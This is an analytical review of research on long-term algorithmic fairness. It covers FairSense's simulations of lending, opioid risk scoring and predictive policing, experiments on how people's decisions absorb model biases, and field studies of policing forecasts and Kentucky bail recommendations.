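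average increase = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₖ)/k − F₁

maximum increase = max(F₁, F₂, …, Fₖ) − F₁

The run above has an average increase of 1 point and a maximum increase of 2. In the run where the gap shrinks to 18, the average is −1 and the maximum is 0. The average is better for detecting a trend, and the maximum for avoiding severe unfairness at any time. Developers can also add their own measures, such as how quickly the system becomes biased or how often it exceeds a limit.

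FairSense repeats each configuration until the average score over its runs is precise enough:

1.96 × s / (M√n) < 0.05

Here n is the number of runs, M is their mean score and s is the standard deviation. The aim is to be 95 percent confident that the estimate is within 5 percent of the true mean. Nine runs are enough if the standard deviation is 7.5 percent of the mean, but 97 are needed if it is 25 percent. The three case studies averaged about 9, 11 and 22 runs per configuration, so runs with the same settings must have given fairly similar results.

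The rule works less well if the gap hardly changes, because tiny differences between runs are then large relative to the mean. If the average increase is negative, the published formula is satisfied immediately, however much the runs vary. A developer who uses that measure should replace M with its absolute value and probably also set a margin in percentage points.

### Ranking the parameters

After the runs, FairSense fits a regression, which estimates how the unfairness score y depends on the parameters p:

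y = Σ βᵢpᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ + ε

The coefficient βᵢ is the effect of parameter i, βᵢⱼ is how that effect changes with parameter j, and ε is the remaining error. The program puts numerical parameters on a common scale, so each coefficient is the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in the values tested.

FairSense then divides the variation in y among these terms. A term's share, written η², is the variation it accounts for divided by the total. Statisticians commonly call a share of 1 percent small, 6 percent medium and 14 percent large. Tracing variation in a result back to the inputs in this way is called sensitivity analysis.

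She and colleagues applied the method to three systems, using models and data from earlier research:

| | Lending | Opioid risk scoring | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 768 | 168 | 105 |
| Runs | 6,844 | 1,780 | 2,304 |
| Gap measured | Approval rates of Black and white applicants | Average risk scores of men and women | Over-policing scores of city districts |
| Average change by the last round | Up 3.2% | 0.253% to 2.859% | 0.739% to 21.522% |
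| Most influential parameter | Lending policy | Type of model | Discovery rate outside hot spots |
| Its share of the variance | 77% | 97% | 69% |
| Share explained by all terms | 97% | 99.5% | 74% |

### Lending

Each of the 768 configurations combines one of two policies, maximizing profit or equal opportunity, with four other settings. The bank's loss on a default has eight possible values (3 to 10 times its gain on a repaid loan), the points a repayment adds have four (8 to 20), the points a default removes have four (16 to 40), and the shift function has three modes. The population comes from the same credit scores that Liu and colleagues used.

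About 45 percent of the configurations had an average increase of more than 5 percent, and 17 percent had an average increase of at least 10 percent. Since the overall average was 3.2 percent, most of the others must have had little or no increase.

She et al. conclude that the profit-maximizing policy "can greatly improve long-term fairness". Based on their coefficients, its advantage is about 2.5 percentage points of maximum increase. The bank's loss on a default, including its interaction with the policy, explains another 17 percent of the variance. The number of points a defaulter loses, including its interaction with the policy, explains less than 3 percent.

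The interactions are the most useful part of this result for a design team. Under equal opportunity, reducing the bank's loss by one standard deviation increased the gap's growth by 0.85 points. Under profit maximization, the same reduction changed it by less than 0.01 points. The borrower's penalty for defaulting shows the same pattern. A team that wants equal opportunity therefore has good reason to find out how defaulting affects its borrowers, though the answer would barely change this measure for a team that only maximizes profit.

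### Opioid risk scoring

Opioids are strong painkillers that can cause addiction. US states run programs to monitor prescriptions, and many of these use NarxCare, software that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 999. Doctors and pharmacists see the score and may reduce the prescription. Yining She and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a patient with an inflated score gets too little medicine and therefore visits more doctors, which raises the score further.

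The simulation used a published prediction model and hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a public dataset, rather than NarxCare itself. The configurations combined two types of model, seven thresholds at which a doctor acts on the score, and 12 sets of assumptions about how patients' visits and prescriptions change. The choice of model had the largest effect. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, widened the gap between men and women more than a neural network did.

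The 97 percent share of variance corresponds to a difference of only about 1.2 percentage points. The gap also grew by roughly 2 points or more with the neural network, so choosing the better model would reduce the growth without stopping it. The variance share does not show this because it measures only the differences between configurations, not any increase they have in common.

A bias test at launch would probably have missed most of this, since the initial gap averaged only a quarter of a point. But the researchers measured unfairness in risk scores, not in who gets painkillers. The doctor's threshold can affect the gap in scores only indirectly, through later visits and prescriptions, and it had almost no influence in the regression. If they had measured the gap in prescriptions, the threshold could have mattered much more.

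### Policing

This case adapts Akpinar and colleagues' simulation of crime in Bogotá by adding feedback. In FairSense's version, the software selects 50 hot spots a day, the police discover a larger share of incidents in and around them than elsewhere, and the software learns from the discoveries. The configurations vary the discovery rate in hot spots (80 to 100 percent), the discovery rate elsewhere (20 to 50 percent) and how far a hot spot's effect extends.

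The average difference between districts rose from under 1 percent to almost 22 percent. About a fifth of the configurations had an increase of more than 25 percent. Unfairness grew less when the police discovered more incidents outside the hot spots, and slightly more when they discovered more inside them. Yining She and colleagues suggest that sending some officers to other areas might therefore improve long-term fairness.

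The direction of this effect is plausible, since the software's data are less distorted when the two discovery rates are closer. The size of the increase is less convincing, because a discovery rate of at least 80 percent seems high given that Semsar and colleagues gave a single officer a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime in the same neighborhood. If patrols discover fewer crimes, the contrast between hot spots and other places is smaller and the feedback is weaker.

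### Simulating fewer configurations

The number of configurations grows quickly as developers add parameters. Ten parameters with two possible values each already make 1,024. To avoid running them all, FairSense uses a covering array, a small set of configurations in which every pair of parameter values occurs together at least once. With three parameters, four configurations out of eight are enough:

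| Policy | Points for repaying | Points lost by defaulting |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 8 | 16 |
| Profit | 20 | 40 |
| Equal opportunity | 8 | 40 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 | 16 |

Each policy appears with each value of the other two parameters, and all four combinations of points occur once. A stricter version covers every combination of three values.

| Case | All configurations | Covering all pairs | Covering all triples |
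|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 (2.3 hours) | 33 (6 minutes) | 135 (24 minutes) |
| Opioid risk scoring | 168 (3.9 hours) | 28 (39 minutes) | 85 (2 hours) |
| Policing | 105 (119 hours) | 35 (39.5 hours) | 105 (no saving) |

The lending case needed at least 32 configurations because its two longest lists of values, with eight and four entries, form 32 pairs. The reduction is smaller in the policing case because it has only three parameters.

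She and her colleagues compared the rankings from the samples with those from the full sets using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When the samples covered pairs, tau was 0.78 for lending, 0.62 for opioids and 1 for policing. Only one term had a noticeable effect in the opioid case, so the order of the others, and therefore the lower tau, hardly matters.

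A sample that covers every pair of parameter values can still miss an effect that requires three particular values at once. Even with data from every configuration, the regression would not represent such an effect properly, because it includes only single parameters and pairs. This limitation seems harmless in lending and opioid scoring, where the regression explains at least 97 percent of the variance, but in policing it leaves 26 percent unexplained.

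### Trade-offs between fairness and utility

FairSense also looks for Pareto-optimal configurations, in which neither fairness nor utility can be improved without reducing the other. Utility is profit for the bank, predictive performance for the opioid system, and the number of incidents discovered or hot spots correctly predicted for the police.

In lending, one configuration did very well at both making a profit and limiting the maximum increase in the approval gap. Profit conflicted with limiting the average increase in the credit-score gap, but She and colleagues found a compromise with nearly the highest profit and good fairness. In the opioid case, they found no serious conflict between any two measures.

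The trade-off was clearer in the policing case. Of three configurations, the one with the most discovered incidents had only slightly more than the middle one and was much less fair. The fairest was only slightly fairer than the middle one and had far fewer discovered incidents. The middle configuration seems to offer the best compromise, but a police department can't choose it because all three parameters that varied are environmental. The comparison therefore shows how fairness and discoveries differ between possible environments. A comparison of designs would hold the environment fixed and vary the number of hot spots, the software or the allocation of officers. The lending configurations have a milder version of this problem because they also include values that the bank can't set.

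### What the measures leave out

Both measures subtract the gap in the first round, so they can rank an unfair system above a fairer one. The figures below are invented:

| Gap in each of four rounds | Average increase | Maximum increase | Rounds above a 10-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The system with a constant gap of 20 points gets a perfect score on both measures, although the other is fairer in every round. Subtracting the starting gap is useful because a team may want to know how much a feedback loop adds to existing inequality, but the team then has to report the starting gap as well. Since FairSense accepts other measures, it could also count how often a system exceeds a limit, which would correctly rank the second system as fairer.

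This affects the finding that profit maximization is fairer than equal opportunity. Suppose the profit-maximizing bank starts with an approval gap of 30 points and peaks at 31, while the equal-opportunity bank starts at 15 and peaks at 18.5. The maximum increases are 1 and 3.5 points, a difference of 2.5 points in favor of maximizing profit, as in the FairSense results. Yet the equal-opportunity bank has a much smaller gap throughout. She and colleagues do not give the starting gap for each policy, so their results show that the gap grew less under profit maximization, but not that profit maximization is the fairer policy.

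In other simulations, too, the ranking of policies depends on the measure. Srinivasan reported that in the Google simulation that supplied FairSense's lending policies, equal opportunity looked worse when measured by credit scores but better when measured by access to loans. Palit and colleagues compared final gaps in wealth and describe profit maximization as equally harmful in the long term.

Similarly, in policing, Semsar and colleagues found that fairness among neighborhoods changed most slowly with the one-year crime map in six of eight settings, whether they measured police shares alone or in relation to crime. Ranking the methods by how slowly fairness changed would therefore tend to favor the map, although PredPol's method usually had the smaller average gap.

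### Why the ranges matter

A parameter's share of the variance depends on which values the developer tests. Suppose that equal opportunity always adds 2.5 points to the maximum increase, and that the increase changes by 0.5 points for each unit of the bank's loss on a default. The shares would then be as follows:

| Values tested for the bank's loss | Share due to policy | Share due to the bank's loss |
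|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 96% | 4% |
| 3 to 6 | 83% | 17% |
| 3 to 10 | 54% | 46% |

The effect of one unit is the same in every row, but a developer who considers only a narrow range would conclude that the bank's loss is unimportant. One who considers a wide range would give it almost as much attention as the policy.

The policing shares overstate the contrast between the two discovery rates. The shares, 69 and 5 percent, differ by a factor of about 15, but a one-percentage-point change in the rate outside hot spots has about 2.7 times the effect of the same change inside. The shares differ more because they depend on the square of the effect and because the researchers tested a wider range of rates outside hot spots.

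A parameter that never varies has a share of zero. She and colleagues used one type of crime model and always selected 50 hot spots, so the policing case can't show whether either choice matters. The type of software affected how quickly fairness changed in Baltimore, and it might have ranked highly here too. In lending, they did not vary how the bank learns. In the simulation by Palit and colleagues, that choice affected the final wealth gap under a profit-maximizing bank far more than adding a penalty for unequal opportunity did.

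The chosen ranges also affect the comparison of lending policies, because they almost always give the profit-maximizing bank favorable conditions. In 124 of the 128 combinations of the bank's loss, the points for repaying and the points for defaulting, a loan that the bank expects to be profitable does not lower the borrower's expected score, if scores change as these values imply. Liu and colleagues had proved that profit maximization does not reduce a group's average score under that condition. Penalties for refusal could still lower scores.

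A team can repeat the analysis with wider and narrower ranges to check how much its ranking depends on them. It should also look at the coefficients in their original units, because a bank or police department can act on an effect per point more easily than on a share of variance.

### Unvalidated environment models

Yining She and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their simulations against reality. A full check would mean deploying a system in every configuration and recording what happened to people, which they consider extremely difficult and ethically questionable. They took the environment models from published studies and know of no suitable data to compare the simulations with.

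Their main reply is that uncertainty about the environment is a reason to use FairSense. The tool is meant to find out which decisions and uncertainties matter most, and it does not need to forecast what will happen. If nobody knows how much a refusal lowers a credit score, the developer can enter several values and see whether the difference affects fairness. If it does, the team can collect better data. Otherwise, it can spend its time on something else.

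The reply is convincing for uncertain numbers, as long as the ranges include the true values. It is weaker for mechanisms that the developer leaves out. In Dankloff's lending simulation, applicants belong to a social network and can stop applying, depending on how fair they think the bank is. A lending policy based on causal fairness kept participation balanced between the groups and produced less long-term unfairness. A developer could build such behavior into FairSense by changing the shift and sampling functions, but if nobody thinks of it, varying the points for repayment will not reveal that it is missing.

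As indirect evidence, She and colleagues note that their results agree with Liu and colleagues' proof that equal opportunity can backfire and Ensign and colleagues' proof that patrols can become concentrated in one place. The agreement suggests that the program works as intended, but it adds little independent support. The lending case uses the same credit data and similar rules for changing scores, and the policing case assumes that police discover more crime where the software sends them. For opioid scoring, She and colleagues found no earlier study of long-term fairness to compare with.

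The FairSense paper recommends developing environment models with stakeholders and experts, for example by drawing causal loop diagrams, and correcting the models with data from the deployed system. Its case studies included neither step, so it is unclear how much effort a good environment model takes to build, or whether two teams would build similar models of the same system.

### Later work

There seems to be no published study that tests a FairSense ranking against a deployed system. On the web page *feedback loop*, Biswas lists only FairSense and the 2023 workshop paper. Palit and colleagues built their own lending simulator in 2026 and do not cite FairSense. Other researchers could extend the case studies without starting again, because She and colleagues have published the code for the simulations and the sensitivity analysis. The conference gave the code badges for being available,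 functional and reusable, but these software badges do not assess how realistic the environment models are.

*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) presents a related method, which tests whether a bias repair would still work if the data were somewhat different. FairSense instead simulates how a system's own decisions change the data. The 2026 method constructs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, from the training data. It then searches for a plausible variation of the data in which the repair works much less well. Engineers could use this method before deployment, much as they already test software for security and performance, and repeat it whenever the data change.

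## What experiments show about people using model outputs

In FairSense's lending case, a fixed threshold turns every prediction into a decision, but in many real systems a person reads the prediction first. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80 percent of organizations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. A reviewer might catch a model's bias, pass it on, or add a new one.

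Experiments can separate these possibilities because researchers randomly assign each person to see a model's output, a different output or none. A systematic difference in decisions between the groups must then come from the output. The result applies to the task and display the researchers tested.

### Using a score differently for different people

Some US courts use risk scores to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) built such a score from the records of 47,141 released defendants, about 30 percent of whom were arrested again or missed a court date. The model used age, type of offense and criminal history, but not race.

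They then recruited 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants, which included race and gender, and estimated the chance that each would violate the terms of release. A random 304 participants also saw the model's score. Participants earned more for better predictions, according to the formula

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

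where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

| | Average reward | Non-violators rated as high risk |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People did better when they saw the score, but still worse than the score alone. These rewards are less impressive than they look, because answering 50 percent every time earns 0.75. If the defendants in the experiment violated their terms as often as those in the full dataset, answering 30 percent every time would have earned about 0.79. The participants were therefore not very good at the task, and a judge who knows how rare violations are might use a score differently.

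To measure how much the score changed people's estimates, Green and Chen compared the two groups' average predictions for the same defendant:

influence = (t − c)/(r − c)

Here c is the average prediction without the score, t is the average with it, and r is the score. Suppose people without the score estimate a 30 percent risk on average, and the score is 40 percent. If people who see the score estimate 36.8 percent on average, the score's influence is 0.68.

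That was the average influence for Black defendants when the score was higher than people's unaided estimate. For white defendants it was 0.54. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was almost the same for both groups (0.61 and 0.60). People therefore gave more weight to the score for Black defendants than for white defendants only when it was higher than their own estimate.

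Although the difference in influence is 26 percent, the resulting estimates differ little. A higher score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and this gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). It became significant when Green and Chen counted every prediction separately, but that test is weaker because each participant made 25 predictions.

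Participants also rated 30 percent of Black defendants above the score and 29 percent below it, compared with 22 percent above and 37 percent below for white defendants. Race did not significantly predict these departures once the analysis included criminal history. Participants were adding risk for prior arrests and convictions, which the score already counted, and Black defendants had more of them on average. A test that changed only the race in a profile could miss this double-counting.

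The score nevertheless reduced errors for both Black and white defendants. For each group, it closed about 39 percent of the gap between unaided people and the model in the rate of non-violators rated as high risk. People can therefore use a score unevenly and still make fewer errors overall, and a court would have to consider both the uneven use and the improvement.

The experiment gives little support to the claim, often made by proponents of risk scores, that judges can tell when to disregard a score. Participants who were more confident performed slightly worse, and participants' ratings of the score's accuracy and fairness were not significantly related to how accurate or fair it had been on their 25 cases. Only 24 percent of those who saw the score did better than it.

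A score may also change what people are trying to achieve. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, note that many government decisions must balance risk against other goals, so a better risk estimate may not lead to a better decision. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the NeurIPS summary of a talk on their experiments in pretrial release and lending, reports that participants became more averse to risk when they saw a model's assessment. A loan officer who reacted this way might refuse some borderline applicants who meet the bank's threshold, even if the repayment estimates were perfectly accurate.

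### Following the recommendation

Green and Chen's participants adjusted a number, but hiring software often recommends particular people, which makes it easier to go along with the model. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when those recommendations favor one race.

The researchers asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations, half of them well paid and half poorly paid. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for an interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers had checked beforehand that these four résumés were of similar quality. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included to disguise the purpose of the study and to check whether participants were paying attention.

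Participants first chose without any recommendations. In later scenarios, they saw recommendations that favored neither group, favored one moderately or favored one completely. The researchers based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models, and also tested the same bias in reverse. Because they discarded scenarios in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, every remaining shortlist had either two white candidates or one. For the well-paid jobs, the results were as follows:

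| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favoring white candidates | Shortlists with two white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favor white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favor white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favor other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always favor other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups equally without a biased model, but copied a biased model's preferences almost exactly when given one. They departed significantly from those preferences only when the bias was total. The direction of the bias made little difference, so participants were not just using the model as an excuse to act on an existing prejudice.

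Every shortlist included at least one candidate from each group, so the white share of the places rose from 50 to about 63 percent, not to 90 percent. The chance of an interview for a candidate who was not white fell from 75 to 55 percent, which is still a large loss for someone whose résumé is as good as the others.

The equal résumés make the experiment easy to interpret, but they probably made participants more likely to follow the model's recommendations. When candidates are equally good, following the recommendation saves the employer time without leading to a worse hire. The results don't show how often people would choose a clearly weaker candidate because a model recommended him. Participants chose the unqualified candidate, whom the model never recommended, in 15 percent of all scenarios, so some were not reading closely.

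Distrusting the model did not fully protect people from its influence. Among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, complete bias against white candidates still reduced the share of white-majority shortlists for well-paid jobs by about 45 percentage points. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, a complete bias that matched common stereotypes changed choices by only 4 points on average, while an equally strong bias that contradicted them changed choices by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist the biases they recognize, which would make an unfamiliar bias harder for a reviewer to catch.

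They also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening résumés. This test measures how quickly people link groups with ideas, in this case race with social status, and some employers use it in bias training. Taking it first shifted choices away from stereotypes by up to 13 percent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. In the comparison of white and Asian candidates, the shift came from choosing fewer Asian candidates for poorly paid jobs, which an employer might not consider an improvement. There is not yet enough evidence to rely on the test as a safeguard.

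Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies disagree about whether people reduce a model's bias or amplify it. In one study they cite, by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), 260 participants chose between German and Turkish candidates and relied less on the recommendations when they noticed the bias, which fits the idea that visible bias is easier to resist. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* also connects the résumé results with experiments on medical diagnosis and on judging emotions. These studies support the same general mechanism, but their tasks differ, so they don't establish how large the effect would be in a particular company.

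### Learning a bias from the model

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used experiments with a total of 1,401 participants to investigate whether an AI system's bias carries over into judgments that people make on their own. If it does, a recruiter who has copied biased recommendations could remain biased after the company removes the software.

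The main one had three stages:

1. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers. It answered "sad" 65 percent of the time.
3. Another 50 people made the same judgments, first alone and then with the classifier. In each round with the classifier, they gave their own answer before they saw the model's.

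In the third stage, people answered "sad" 50 percent of the time at first, and this rose gradually to 61 percent in the last block of trials after they began seeing the classifier's answers. They answered before seeing the classifier's answer for each set of faces, so they could not have been copying it. When the partner was another person instead of a classifier, the bias did not grow.

Bias increases in the second stage because a model trained on noisy labels can reduce its errors by favoring the more common label. If 53 percent of the training labels are "sad" and the labels have nothing to do with the faces, a model makes the fewest errors by always answering "sad", which turns a bias of 3 points into one of 50. This happened when Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on random labels with a 3-point bias. When they used accurate labels with the same bias, the classifier's bias stayed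 at 3 points. Inconsistent human decisions are therefore risky training data even when their average bias is slight. A bank that trained a model to imitate its loan officers would have to worry about their inconsistency as well as their prejudice.

Whether people changed an answer depended heavily on whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. When the partner disagreed, participants changed their answer 33 percent of the time if the partner was a classifier and 11 percent if it was a person. The rate was 17 percent when the researchers described the classifier as a person and 32 percent when they described a person as AI. Both the partner's label and the partner's answers contributed to the bias that people learned.

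In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were traveling to the right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points on average. People overestimated by 0.6 points before working with it and by 2.7 points afterward. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but Glickman and Sharot found the two effects were equally strong. The improvement is a reason to keep testing and repairing models, because people may learn better judgment from working with a better model.

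A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 percent showed white men. Participants chose which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager, then looked briefly at the generated pictures and chose again. White men's share of the choices rose from 32 to 38 percent. Among participants who saw abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28 to 27 percent.

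These participants made their second choices soon after seeing the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say that further research must determine how long the effect lasts. If it persists, it creates a feedback loop outside the software. A recruiter's learned preference would affect the next hiring records, which could then train the next model.

### When employers have their own preferences

A company might try to use the same influence for good by ranking candidates more fairly, but this works only to the extent that employers follow the ranking. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested this with 1,079 Mechanical Turk participants who acted as employers.

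The researchers collected three lists of workers from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Each list contained seven men and three women, with most or all of the women in the bottom half. Participants saw all ten workers on one page and chose four, in order of preference, for each of three jobs: helping someone move, staffing an event and shopping. The workers appeared in TaskRabbit's order, a random order or a fair ranking, which put the women second, fourth and sixth.

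| Job | Women among first choices: TaskRabbit | Fair | Women among all four choices: TaskRabbit | Random | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10% | 28% | 23% | 27% | 29% |
| Event staffing | 16% | 29% | 30% | 31% | 32% |
| Shopping | 21% | 28% | 29% | 31% | 33% |

The fair ranking greatly increased the number of women whom participants chose first, but had much less effect on the number of women among all four choices. A random order increased that second number nearly as much, so most of the increase came simply from no longer listing women near the bottom.

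The effect of the fair ranking also depended on who was on the list. On one list, where the men had generally completed many more jobs, it increased the share of women among all four choices by only 2 percentage points for moving work, compared with 5 for event staffing and 6 for shopping. On another, where men and women had similar records but the women were in the last three places, it increased the share for moving work by 10 points. On the third, the women's records were at least as good as the men's, and participants already chose many of the women without the fair ranking. It made little difference there, and for event staffing it slightly reduced the number of women chosen.

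Participants in the experiment by Sühr and colleagues chose fewer women for moving than for the other jobs, even after the researchers accounted for the workers' records and positions. Sühr and colleagues conclude that employers' preferences weaken fair ranking in jobs such as moving. But averaged over the three lists, the fair ranking helped women most in moving. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that employers' preferences can keep women's share lower after the ranking improves, and can cancel most of the benefit when the women also have weaker records.

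To check whether fair ranking works equally well for men, the researchers swapped everyone's gender and left the rest of each profile unchanged. With three men on each list, men's share under the fair ranking was 31 percent for moving and 28 percent for event staffing, compared with 29 and 32 percent for women in the corresponding setup. An auditor would find that the ranking treated the two versions identically, but employers' ideas about suitable work changed the results.

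Some participants applied their own fairness rules. In a sample of 100 detailed explanations, about 12 percent described deliberately balancing men and women, and 35 percent described trying to treat similar people alike regardless of gender. A few participants favored one gender for one job and compensated in another. A platform that adjusts its ranking for an average employer could therefore overcorrect for some employers and have no effect on others.

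### Volunteers and professionals

These four studies are good evidence of cause and effect because they used random assignment, but all of them used online participants who worked for a short time and had at most a small bonus at stake. Sühr and colleagues' participants took six minutes on average and earned 85 cents. A judge has training, a public record and years of experience with a particular risk score, and may learn to trust it more or to ignore it. Records of decisions by judges and caseworkers are better evidence of whether this happens, although they usually lack a randomly chosen comparison group.

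The results may also depend on how the experiments presented the choice. Sühr and colleagues told participants that the ranking algorithm had read each candidate's full résumé, which encouraged them to trust it. Wilson and colleagues made participants choose unequal numbers of people from two groups. An employer whose software shows a score for each applicant, or whose recruiters may choose as many people as they like, could get different results. The most useful test for that employer would use its own screens and staff, with fictional applicants so that no one misses out on a real job.

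### A randomized trial with police patrols

One trial did use professionals at work. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested crime forecasts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler) later examined the Los Angeles arrests. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded the vendor PredPol.

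The trial took place in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, an algorithm and a human analyst each prepared a map of the division marking 20 squares, 500 feet on a side, where they predicted burglary, car theft or theft from cars. Officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing which, and could patrol the squares whenever they had time. After leaving out days without an analyst's map, the researchers had 249 days with the algorithm's map and 261 with the analyst's.

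The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either in the divisions as a whole (p = 0.70) or inside the squares (p = 0.40). The total number of arrests was about the same in two divisions and slightly lower on algorithm days in the third. This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that replacing an analyst's map with an algorithm's must make arrests more biased.

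The trial would find no difference between analysts and the algorithm if both sent officers to the same overpoliced neighborhoods, so its nonsignificant result does not show that the arrests were fair. The trial could also have missed small differences. These would be especially hard to see in the division-wide comparison because the squares covered less than a fifth of a square mile per division, and officers also made arrests in the rest of the division.

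Arrests inside the squares roughly doubled on algorithm days. A test of the racial mix of arrests would not detect this increase. For example, if 60 percent of the people arrested are Black or Latino under both maps, doubling the arrests from 10 to 20 means arresting 12 Black or Latino people instead of 6. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's squares. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 percent in the third. This explanation is reasonable, but residents of those squares still experienced more arrests.

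The trial provides little evidence about runaway feedback because, as Semsar and colleagues note, it did not examine where police became concentrated after long use of the software. Brantingham and colleagues argue that feedback is less of a concern because the algorithm learned from crimes that the public mostly reports, not from arrests. But the simulation of Bogotá showed that such reports can also be uneven.

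Running the same trial for longer would not have measured long-term feedback. Each division switched between the two maps from day to day, so any effect of the algorithm's patrols on the crime records would also have been present on the analyst's days. To measure this feedback, a city would have to assign whole divisions to one method for a year or more and keep their records separate. It would need many more than three divisions, because local changes in crime could easily cause a difference between a few.

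## What studies of deployed systems found

Few court or agency records come from randomized trials, so researchers must construct a comparison. They can compare a system's decisions with those the model would have produced alone, or with those people made before they had the model. These comparisons measure different things, so a system can do well on one and poorly on the other.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

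After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the conditions under which the defendant can leave jail before trial. These often include money bail, an amount the defendant must post before release. Kentucky has used risk assessments in these decisions since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied a period in which the state kept the same risk score but changed what judges were supposed to do with it.

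The score was a checklist with weights from a regression on past cases, much simpler than most machine-learning models. It gave points mainly for criminal history, such as an earlier failure to appear in court. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A court officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided within minutes. In June 2011, a new law recommended that everyone at low or moderate risk be released without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

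High-risk defendants received no recommendation before or after the law, so Albright used them as a comparison group. In about 131,000 first bail decisions, the law raised the rate of lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent.

The results by race come from the March 2024 version of the paper. Before the law, Black and white defendants received lenient bail at similar rates. The law raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. Albright calculates that if judges had followed the recommendations, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

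A test of the recommendations alone would probably have raised little concern. Race is not among the factors Albright describes, so changing a defendant's race would not have changed the score. A gap of 3.3 points is also small when about 90 percent of all defendants qualify. The system was less fair than its score and, by this measure, less fair than the judges had been without recommendations. However, Black defendants received lenient bail more often than before, so they were worse off only relative to white defendants.

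The obvious explanation is that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants, but most of the difference arose between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants had changed their decisions less for everyone. An invented example with two judges shows how this creates a gap across the state:

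| | White defendants | Given lenient bail | Black defendants | Given lenient bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 90 | 54 (60%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Judge 2 | 60 | 18 (30%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Both judges | 150 | 72 (48%) | 50 | 18 (36%) |

Neither judge treats the two groups differently, but the overall gap is 12 points, and training each judge to ignore race would not reduce it. The state would have to find out why the second judge rarely follows the recommendation. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political protection in more racially mixed places. But the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included whether the county was rural, so this is only one possibility.

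### What changed the judges' decisions

Albright explains the overall effect by arguing that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. To test this, Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors at all. Judges would have known without a score that these people were low risk, so the label added no information. The share of these cases with lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

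To keep lenient bail at its earlier rate, the state would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4, but it chose to recommend it for scores below 14. The predictions would be identical under either cutoff, so testing their accuracy could not distinguish the two policies.

The roughly 150-page law made other changes too. It told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, so Albright removed those offenses from the data. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used the level in about 80 percent of cases, and that the recommendation alone raised the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants near the cutoff, an increase of 30 to 40 percent. These corrections make the overall effect fairly convincing. The racial results deserve more caution, because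 the data cover less than three months before the law and the 2025 version omits those results from its main text.

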